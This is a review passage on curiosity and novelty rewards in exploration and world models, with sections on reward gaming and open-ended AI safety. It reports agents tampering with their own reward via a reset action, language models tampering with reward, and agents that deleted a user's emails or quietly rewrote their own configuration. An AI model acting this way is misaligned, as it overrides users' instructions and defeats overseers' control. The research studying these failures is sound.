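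PROWL-1 has two safeguards against useless failures. A constraint keeps the agent close to realistic play, because otherwise it could make the simulator fail with sequences of actions that no player would use. A store of difficult sessions prioritizes those the simulator still gets wrong over those it has learned. The second safeguard saves computation, but it could keep a failure in training indefinitely if the outcome is random. Hawke does not explain how the system would distinguish such a failure from one that more training could fix.

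The agent discovered a sudden 180-degree turn followed by a dash, which the human recordings did not contain. The original simulator's picture broke down halfway through the turn, while the improved one showed the turn correctly. Hawke also describes steadier objects, fewer visual errors and better performance in Minecraft scenes outside the training data.

Hawke describes these gains qualitatively, and the measurements are in a separate preprint. The baseline is a fixed simulator trained only on human demonstrations. The comparison shows that the extra training fixed some of that simulator's failures, but it can't show whether the same amount of random play or more human play would have fixed them too.

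### A simulator of the command line

A terminal is a text window in which a user types commands and the computer prints the results. A world model of a terminal predicts those results. For example, if the user creates a file called notes.txt and then lists the files, the model should predict that the list will include notes.txt.

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reported on a terminal world model from Induction Labs. Its training method, "intrinsic discovery", lets a model learn from experience it gathers through its own exploration. The method reached up to five times more diverse states, and the resulting model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on a held-out terminal benchmark.

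The importance of the first result depends on what curiosity was compared with. Reaching five times as many different states as random typing in a terminal would be easy, because random typing produces little except error messages. Outdoing a capable language model working on varied tasks by the same factor would be much more impressive. The measure of diversity also matters, since a thousand files with different names may all behave the same way.

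The win over GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the finished model predicts terminals well, which is a more useful result than a count of states. But a model trained specifically on terminal data has an advantage over a general one, wherever that data came from. To isolate the effect of exploration, researchers would need to train the same starting model on an equal amount of other terminal data. The claim that training used no human-supervised data applies only to the exploration stage, so the model may have been trained on human data earlier.

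One source of such data is agents' ordinary training for a task reward. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues observe that standard training teaches an agent which commands to issue but ignores the terminal's replies. Their method also trains the agent to predict those replies. A failed attempt may earn no task reward, but its error messages contain information about how the computer works. An agent can therefore learn a world model while pursuing a task, without a curiosity reward.

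### Gathering evidence against a theory

Exploration can also improve a language model's predictions without changing the model, as in WorldLLM, which revises its plain-language hypotheses instead. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, tested it in a text game where water makes seeds grow, a grown plant feeds a small animal, and two grown plants feed a large one. The system has three parts:

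- A language model predicts the result of each action, using the current hypotheses H.
- A second language model sees recent results and proposes new sets of hypotheses.
- A small neural network chooses actions and earns r = −ln P(s′ | s, a, H), where P is the probability that the first model gave to the result s′ of action a in state s.

If the first model assigns a 1 percent probability to a watered seed producing a plant, the agent earns a reward of 4.6 when a plant grows. If a new hypothesis, such as "water makes seeds grow", raises the probability to 50 percent, the reward falls to 0.7 and other actions become more attractive.

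The program always accepts new hypotheses that make the latest results more probable, and sometimes accepts slightly worse ones. For example, if the logarithm of the probability of all the results falls by 1, the chance of acceptance is e⁻¹, or 37 percent. This lets the search leave a set of hypotheses that no small change would improve.

The table shows how often the correct result was among the model's three most probable predictions. The figures are averages of eight runs.

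| How the system chose actions | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration or hypotheses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 18% | 0% | 4% |
| Prediction error | 74% | 2% | 29% |
| Learning progress | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Learning progress, by hand-made category | 40% | 2% | 8% |
| Curriculum written by hand | 85% | 60% | 54% |

Prediction error clearly beat random actions at growing plants. The results for large animals are less certain because they varied widely between runs and the test contained only three examples. The hypotheses could also reduce accuracy. The model was always right about picking up a single object when it had no hypotheses, but it was right only 67 percent of the time with those from the prediction-error agent.

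Prediction error also suited this game partly by chance, because descriptions of complicated events were longer and harder for the language model to predict. The reward therefore led the agent towards the events that mattered most. Levy and colleagues do not expect this to happen in more complex environments. The agent rewarded for learning progress mostly collected examples of movement, so its hypotheses explained little else.

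Another test suggests that the main problem was turning the agent's observations into useful hypotheses. When the researchers trained the language model directly on the prediction-error agent's observations, it made no mistakes by the same three-guess measure. But when the game described the same events in different words, this model's score for growing plants fell to 7 percent, while every version with hypotheses scored 0 percent.

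### Where uncertainty estimates fail

An exploring agent needs to know where its world model is wrong before it has seen the correct answer. Ensemble disagreement and other uncertainty measures can estimate this, but Liu and colleagues argue that they have the same blind spots as the world model. The estimates are good where data are plentiful and there is little need to explore, but poor where data are scarce. Suppose a robot's recordings include many cups but almost no drawers. Five models trained on them might all predict that a drawer will stay shut when the robot pulls the handle. They would disagree little, so the robot would have no reason to try pulling one.

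World Action Verifier (WAV) avoids relying only on the world model's own uncertainty. It starts from the relation

p(s′ | s, a) ∝ p(s′ | s) · p(a | s, s′)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The first factor on the right is how plausible the next state is, which a model can learn from video without action labels. The second is how likely the action is, given the change from s to s′. An inverse model can learn this from the few features that the action affects, such as the gripper and the drawer, while ignoring the rest of the room.

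To choose an action, the robot uses a video model to propose several possible future states and an inverse model to suggest an action that might lead to each. The world model then predicts the result of each action. In the drawer example, the video model proposes an open drawer, the inverse model suggests pulling the handle, and the world model predicts that the drawer will stay shut. The predicted result is very different from the proposed state, so the robot tries pulling the handle and adds the result to its data.

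Liu and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear world, that inverse models have the greatest advantage when data are scarce. One part of their lower limit on that advantage is

(n − 2d_z − 1) / (n − (d_s + d_a) − 1)

where n is the number of labelled examples, and d_s, d_a and d_z are the numbers of features in the whole scene, in the action and in the relevant part of the scene. With 100, 5 and 5 features, this factor is 7.8 for 120 examples but only 1.05 for 2,000. The proof assumes that the program already knows which features are relevant. It also compares inverse models with ordinary world models, so it supports the method more directly than it supports the claim about uncertainty estimates.

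The researchers compared WAV with random choice, uncertainty, learning progress and an "oracle" that knew the world model's true errors. In a simple grid world, WAV's predictions were about as good as the oracle's and better than those of the other methods. The researchers focused on the second of three rounds of data collection, where the differences were largest. In six simulated robot tasks, WAV also beat the other methods, especially with few recordings. The paper reports that WAV was twice as sample-efficient as existing methods and improved the performance of policies trained with the world model by about 22 percent.

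These tests measured how well WAV chooses data rather than how well it explores. In the robot tasks, it selected from existing recordings of policies trained on expert demonstrations. How noise affects WAV is also an open question. The researchers tested the inverse model with floor tiles that changed colour at random, but did not test how WAV chooses data in those environments. A video model that proposed random colours could create mismatches that no training would remove.

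### Did exploration build the simulators?

Savov and colleagues came closest to building a game simulator from exploration, because even their starting model had learned from random play instead of human play. They also trained new simulators on the explorer's data alone. With all frames generated at once, these scored 0.37, 0.09 and 0.85 for response to actions in the three games, compared with 1.47, 0.57 and 1.55 for simulators that had first learned from random play in many games. The test shows that this broad earlier training contributed a great deal. It doesn't rule out exploration alone, because the new simulators had far less training in total.

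PROWL-1 improved a simulator that had already learned from human data, and WorldLLM made its predictions with a language model that had learned from human text. WAV's robot world models also started with expert demonstrations. Self-play pretraining by Cowsik and colleagues began with random weights and no human data, but their learner predicts the output of programs, not how an environment responds to actions. The evidence therefore supports using exploration to extend or repair a large simulator, but not yet to replace recordings.

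### Is random exploration a fair baseline?

Random play is a fair comparison for someone who has no other way to collect data, but it is easy to beat. In CoinRun, another platform game, Savov and colleagues trained an agent to raise the game's score, then trained a simulator on its play. The simulator's image accuracy was 34.4 decibels, compared with 31.7 for one trained on random play, and its response to actions was 1.89, compared with 0.70. The test sessions also came from a score-seeking agent, which favoured the simulator trained on that kind of play. Still, an agent with an ordinary task reward can also reach scenes that random play misses.

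For their three main games, the researchers again took test sessions from agents that had learned to raise the score, but they did not train a simulator on such agents' play, so the results do not show whether curiosity collected better data than a task reward would have. The explorer's clearest advantage is that it also works in games without a usable score.

In WorldLLM, the curious agents also had more experience than the random agent. They practised on 3,600 observations in each round and handed over the last 150, while the random agent collected only 150. This comparison is fair if actions take almost no time or effort, as in a small text game, but not if a robot has to perform each one. WAV's random baseline was harder to beat because it drew from recordings of robots that already had some skill.

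Researchers could run a stronger test by training one simulator on human recordings, then training separate copies on more human play, play by a score-seeking agent, and exploration. Each source would get the same budget, and the explorer's practice would count towards its share. Researchers could then test each copy on actions that none of the three sources had favoured.

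## Can a novelty reward be gamed, and is it safer than a task reward?

A novelty or curiosity reward doesn't measure progress on a task, but an agent can still raise it in ways that defeat its purpose, as in the noisy-TV problem. Intrinsic rewards also depend on information held by the agent, a weakness that many task rewards lack. A program outside the maze robot can check whether the robot has reached the exit. A novelty reward has to use the robot's own record of where it has been, and a surprise reward has to use its predictions, so an agent that can alter either can alter its reward.

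### Worthless novelty and tampering

If the maze robot earns β/√N for its Nth visit to a square, it can game this reward in two ways. It can seek out squares that are new but useless, such as empty floor outside the maze. Or, if it finds a way to erase its tally of visits, it can stay where it is and keep erasing. Every step then counts as a first visit and earns the full β, even though the robot has found nothing new.

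*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) similarly distinguishes "farming", which exploits a cycle of rewarding events in the world, from "wireheading", which tampers with the agent's own reward channel. Everitt and colleagues, whose terms Metoyer adopts, also separate changing the reward function from changing its inputs. Erasing the tally changes the inputs. A better formula can make an agent lose interest in a television, but it offers little protection if the agent controls the formula's inputs.

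### A capped reward and a reset button

It might seem that a reward is safe if an agent can only ever earn a little of it. Metoyer tested this with agents that had three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need h lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The reward is the fall in the total drive D:

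D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²  and  r = D(before) − D(after)

Picking up a key takes one need from 0.5 to 0 and earns a reward of 0.25. As the need grows back to 0.5, the agent gradually loses the same 0.25, so dropping the key and picking it up again brings no lasting gain. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so the total can't exceed 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

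Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. In DoorKey, a small grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents trained with both the task reward and the needs learned to do this in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when the reset action was available. In a second task, the number of successful runs fell from 20 of 20 to none.

An agent that maximised the reward would have avoided this failure. In 200 sampled layouts of each task, an agent could always earn at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and also solving the task. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7, almost all of it from keeping their needs low. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent of episodes. They hadn't learned to press the reset constantly either, since their actions stayed close to random and in two of the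 four settings they pressed it less often than chance. They failed to learn the task while an easier reward was available. A proof that the best policy behaves well is therefore weak protection, because a learning algorithm may never find that policy.

In one of these settings, Metoyer also compared the needs with no intrinsic reward. The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in all 20 with the needs added, and in only 1 with the reset added as well. Penalizing each press fixed the problem when the penalty was large enough. A penalty of 0.01 led to 3 successes in 20 runs, while penalties of 0.1 and 1 both led to 20. In a simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing once the penalty exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer did not test any penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so it is unclear whether the trained agents needed one higher than about 0.011.

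Farming was less predictable. When the needs grew quickly, up to 18 of 20 DoorKey agents ended up repeatedly dropping and picking up the key, even though agents that did this at the fastest growth rate lost reward overall. Starting some agents in the goal's room early in training made no difference, with 10 of 20 farming compared with 9 before, which counts against Metoyer's suspicion that agents started farming before they had ever found the goal. Farming disappeared when Metoyer turned off a step in the learning algorithm that rescales its estimates, and it never lasted in the second task.

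### Can a search find a reward that resists tampering?

A person designed those three needs by hand. In a second paper from November 2026, Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, asked whether an automatic search would find a better reward. Each candidate had four needs, tied to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. The drive was a weighted sum,

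V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

and the reward was again the fall in the drive. The search could adjust each need's weight, how far one event relieved it and how fast it grew back, which makes twelve numbers in all. Only one of the four needs concerns novelty, and every agent also received the task reward. The experiment therefore tests a mixture of drives as a supplement to a task reward, and says little about novelty on its own.

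Metoyer scored each candidate by training agents with it on two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, and averaging their success rate over all of training. This average is the area under the learning curve, and it is close to 1 for an agent that learns almost immediately. Metoyer tested 120 candidates generated by CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that shifts its sampling towards settings that have worked, and another 120 from a random search. Metoyer then retrained agents with the three best candidates from each search, using new random seeds, and kept one winner per search.

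The held-out task, which neither search had used, had several closed doors, a key in a side room and a locked door in front of the target. The table shows the average area for 20 runs with each reward. The number in brackets is how many runs were succeeding at least 90 percent of the time by the end.

| Reward added to the task reward | Held-out task | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
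| Novelty of views within an episode | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Winner of the random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Winner of the CMA-ES search | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| The three hand-designed needs | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

Agents trained with the CMA-ES winner learned the held-out task better than those trained with the other searched reward, the novelty bonus or the task reward alone. Metoyer had published the planned comparisons before starting the search, which makes the result more convincing than if they had been chosen afterwards. Novelty by itself helped in DoorKey but hardly at all in the other two tasks, at least with the one weight Metoyer tried.

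The hand-designed needs did much better still on the held-out task, solving it in 20 of 20 runs, against 4 for the CMA-ES winner. But they had an advantage there because their reward counted only task-specific events, namely picking up a key and opening the locked door. In UnlockPickup, where the same needs responded to any object or door, the searched rewards did better. Metoyer suggests that in the held-out task the CMA-ES winner's need to open doors was used up on the first door, while the hand-designed need kept growing until the agent opened the right one. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two rewards differ in other ways.

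The evolutionary search may not have been necessary, since the two winners showed no clear difference on the tasks they had been selected for. Metoyer tentatively suggests that success depended mainly on four yes-or-no choices: a positive weight for picking things up, a positive weight for opening doors, and no regrowth of either need. About one random candidate in 16 gets all four right, so 120 candidates would include seven or eight.

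#### Adding the reset action

Metoyer then retrained agents in DoorKey with the CMA-ES winner, with and without a free reset action. With the reset action, the average area fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of successful runs fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with no intrinsic reward scored 0.286 (the first DoorKey figure in the table), so a searched reward that agents could tamper with seems to have been worse than none. That comparison used different random seeds, and Metoyer had not planned a statistical test for it.

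Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the reward's weights. All four needs start at 0.5, so pressing the reset at the first step pays

(0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) × 0.5² ≈ 0.64

which is also the most intrinsic reward that any episode can provide. The press removes the reward's guidance as well. In this reward, only the need for new views grows back, so after one press the agent earns nothing more for picking up the key or opening the door in that episode. Agents with the reset collected 0.637 per episode on average, compared with 0.592 for agents without it, while learning much less. As before, they did not press especially often. By the end of training they pressed on 7.9 percent of steps, about half the rate of an agent choosing among its seven actions at random.

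The search could not have selected against this failure because its training tasks had no reset action. Metoyer recommends including exploits that designers can anticipate in the training tasks, but this doesn't address unforeseen exploits. The test also gave the agents a button, so it doesn't show that they would discover a way to tamper unaided. It covered only one searched reward, one learning algorithm and one small grid world. Metoyer cites Denison and colleagues as evidence that tampering can arise in more capable systems. They found that language models trained in environments they could game sometimes later tampered with their own reward.

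### Creativity and control

A designer might prevent all tampering and still dislike what an open-ended system produces. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether people can steer such a system without losing its creativity. They distinguish what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. The first two nearly coincide for a designer who wants an accurate classifier and can reward accuracy, but a designer who rewards novelty in the hope of producing intelligence is guessing that novelty will eventually lead to it.

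Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with evolution, treated as if it were a search for beneficial intelligence. Evolution favoured only survival and reproduction, but it produced people who are driven by hunger and sexual desire, and who overeat and use birth control. They think nearly everything of moral worth came from people outgrowing evolution's incentives, so they don't regard this gap as simply a failure. But an artificial agent could also outgrow its incentives in a direction that nobody wants.

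Past attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, while cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The paper therefore proposes experiments rather than a method. Researchers could run an open-ended search, copy it partway through, continue the copies with different random seeds and measure how far their results diverge. They could also test how many behaviours a novelty search can find without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is hard because an ordinary novelty search has to run a behaviour to determine whether it is dangerous. The paper also proposes having people guide the selection and developing tools that automatically explain unfamiliar designs.

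Rohin Shah, in *Alignment Newsletter #115*, welcomed this work but expected it to look much like safety work on ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Shah thought open-ended search makes the existing problems harder but doesn't add new kinds. Metoyer's results fit this view fairly well, because tampering with a reward's inputs is also a familiar concern with task rewards. Shah was most interested in studying how an environment shapes the agents that learn in it, such as what would make them averse to risk.

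Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, disagree. They first made their argument in 2025 and revised it for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that the risks of open-ended systems differ in kind from those of systems with a bounded task, and that safety work should come before deployment. They start from the definition by Hughes and colleagues, under which an open-ended system must always go on to produce something harder to predict than what came before. An observer at time t may estimate that the system's next product carries a risk below some acceptable limit ε, while a later product exceeds it:

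R_t(next product) ≤ ε, but R_t(later product) > ε

Passing a safety test today would then be poor evidence about what the system will produce next year.

This is a good argument for repeated testing, but it doesn't show that the risk grows. A very surprising theorem can be harmless. The same definition also requires that an observer gets better at predicting the system by watching it, which should help the people overseeing it. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion about alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. They also contrast open-ended systems with reinforcement learning agents, whose fixed reward makes high-scoring behaviour more predictable. That predictability is limited, since the designers of the CoastRunners agent knew its reward exactly and still didn't foresee that it would circle in the lagoon.

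Their real-world examples come from agents that lacked a novelty reward. When its working memory filled up, an agent built with the software OpenClaw lost an instruction to ask first, then deleted a user's emails. Another agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed only two weeks later. These cases show that systems that run for a long time or modify themselves can drift from their instructions, but they are weak evidence about novelty rewards because the first agent was pursuing an ordinary task.

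The remedies proposed by Sheth and colleagues include:

- cheap monitors that check every product and pass suspicious ones to people or more capable systems,
- limits on how far each new product may differ from behaviour known to be safe,
- fixed rules that hold however the system changes,
- safety tests and alignment methods that develop alongside the system.

The second remedy directly restricts novelty. Sheth and colleagues accept this restriction and argue that no system can maximize speed, novelty and safety at once. They would allow more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery. They also accept that open-ended methods can improve safety, for example by generating varied attacks that expose a model's weaknesses. People can inspect each result of such testing before it affects anyone.

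Both papers offer arguments and proposals but no experiments, so neither shows whether a novelty reward leads to more harm than a task reward. In principle, a novelty reward avoids one danger, which is that an agent will pursue a badly chosen task regardless of the harm it causes. But a reward for novelty alone gives the agent no reason to avoid harm. If breaking a vase produces a sight the agent has never seen, the agent is rewarded for breaking it.

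### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk has proposed curiosity itself as a safeguard. When he launched the company xAI in July 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted his theory that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". On this theory, an AI that wanted to understand the universe would want to see what people do next. Musk still held this view in October 2026, when he named truth-seeking and curiosity as the most important principle for AI safety in an interview covered by Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026).

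The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged the argument in an interview with Musk in February 2026. He said that people may be more interesting than rocks, but an AI could turn the same atoms into something more interesting than people. Musk replied that removing humanity would free up material for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much alike, while losing the information about how humanity might develop. Musk was assuming that the AI would make more copies of the same robot, and Patel pointed out that it could make a million different kinds. Musk also said that he was describing probabilities, not certainties, and that he did not expect people to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than themselves.

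Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), argues that humans would not be safe just because an AI found them interesting. Scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as informative as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also stop studying humans once it had learned enough, or find that simulated people take fewer resources to study than real ones.

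Gruaz and colleagues' agents that sought information gain lost direction once they knew their world, which gives some support to the worry that a curious AI would move on from people. People are far more complicated than a maze, so an AI might take a very long time to learn all it could about them. Alexander also suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a loophole, a stimulus that people would find very dull but that scores higher than anything people do. A television showing static is such a stimulus for a surprise-seeking agent.

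Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal reliably. An AI rewarded for acting curiously might learn to explore jungles and distant moons, but the goal it acquires might be to know every fact about the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* similarly argues that instilling perfect curiosity would be about as hard as instilling human values, without the benefit. Alexander adds that people can tell an obedient AI to be curious and later tell it to stop, but an AI that values only curiosity has no reason to obey an instruction to stop.

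Nate Soares argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that an AI can act curious without valuing curiosity. People use "curiosity" for something they value for its own sake, for a drive that evolution gave them, and for behaviour that helps them understand the world, such as investigating surprises. An AI that wants to achieve anything difficult will probably need the behaviour, but it could investigate a surprise just because the answer will be useful, as it could avoid walking in front of a truck without fearing death. Exploration is therefore poor evidence that an AI values knowledge, and worse evidence that it shares any other human value. Soares also thinks that keeping people around would be an inefficient way to satisfy curiosity.

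A commenter on the post takes this further, arguing that animals need curiosity because each one starts life ignorant and has to learn quickly, whereas artificial agents can copy what other agents have learned. The commenter adds that a large group of agents could explore without any member being curious, if each were given a different theory to act on. Another commenter expects powerful AI systems to have a curiosity drive anyway, because it is an effective way to learn before a system is clever enough to plan its own investigations.

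The experiments with artificial agents partly support both commenters. Agents learned many tasks well without an intrinsic reward, but when task rewards were rare, they often succeeded only with a curiosity bonus. Developers therefore have a practical reason to reward curiosity during training. None of these experiments addressed whether the finished system would then value knowledge for its own sake.

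The proposal that a curious AI would protect people is also untested. Researchers could test a modest version in an artificial world such as Lenia, where an agent can destroy the patterns it studies. They could reward the agent for learning progress, wait until its predictions stopped improving, and count how many patterns remained.
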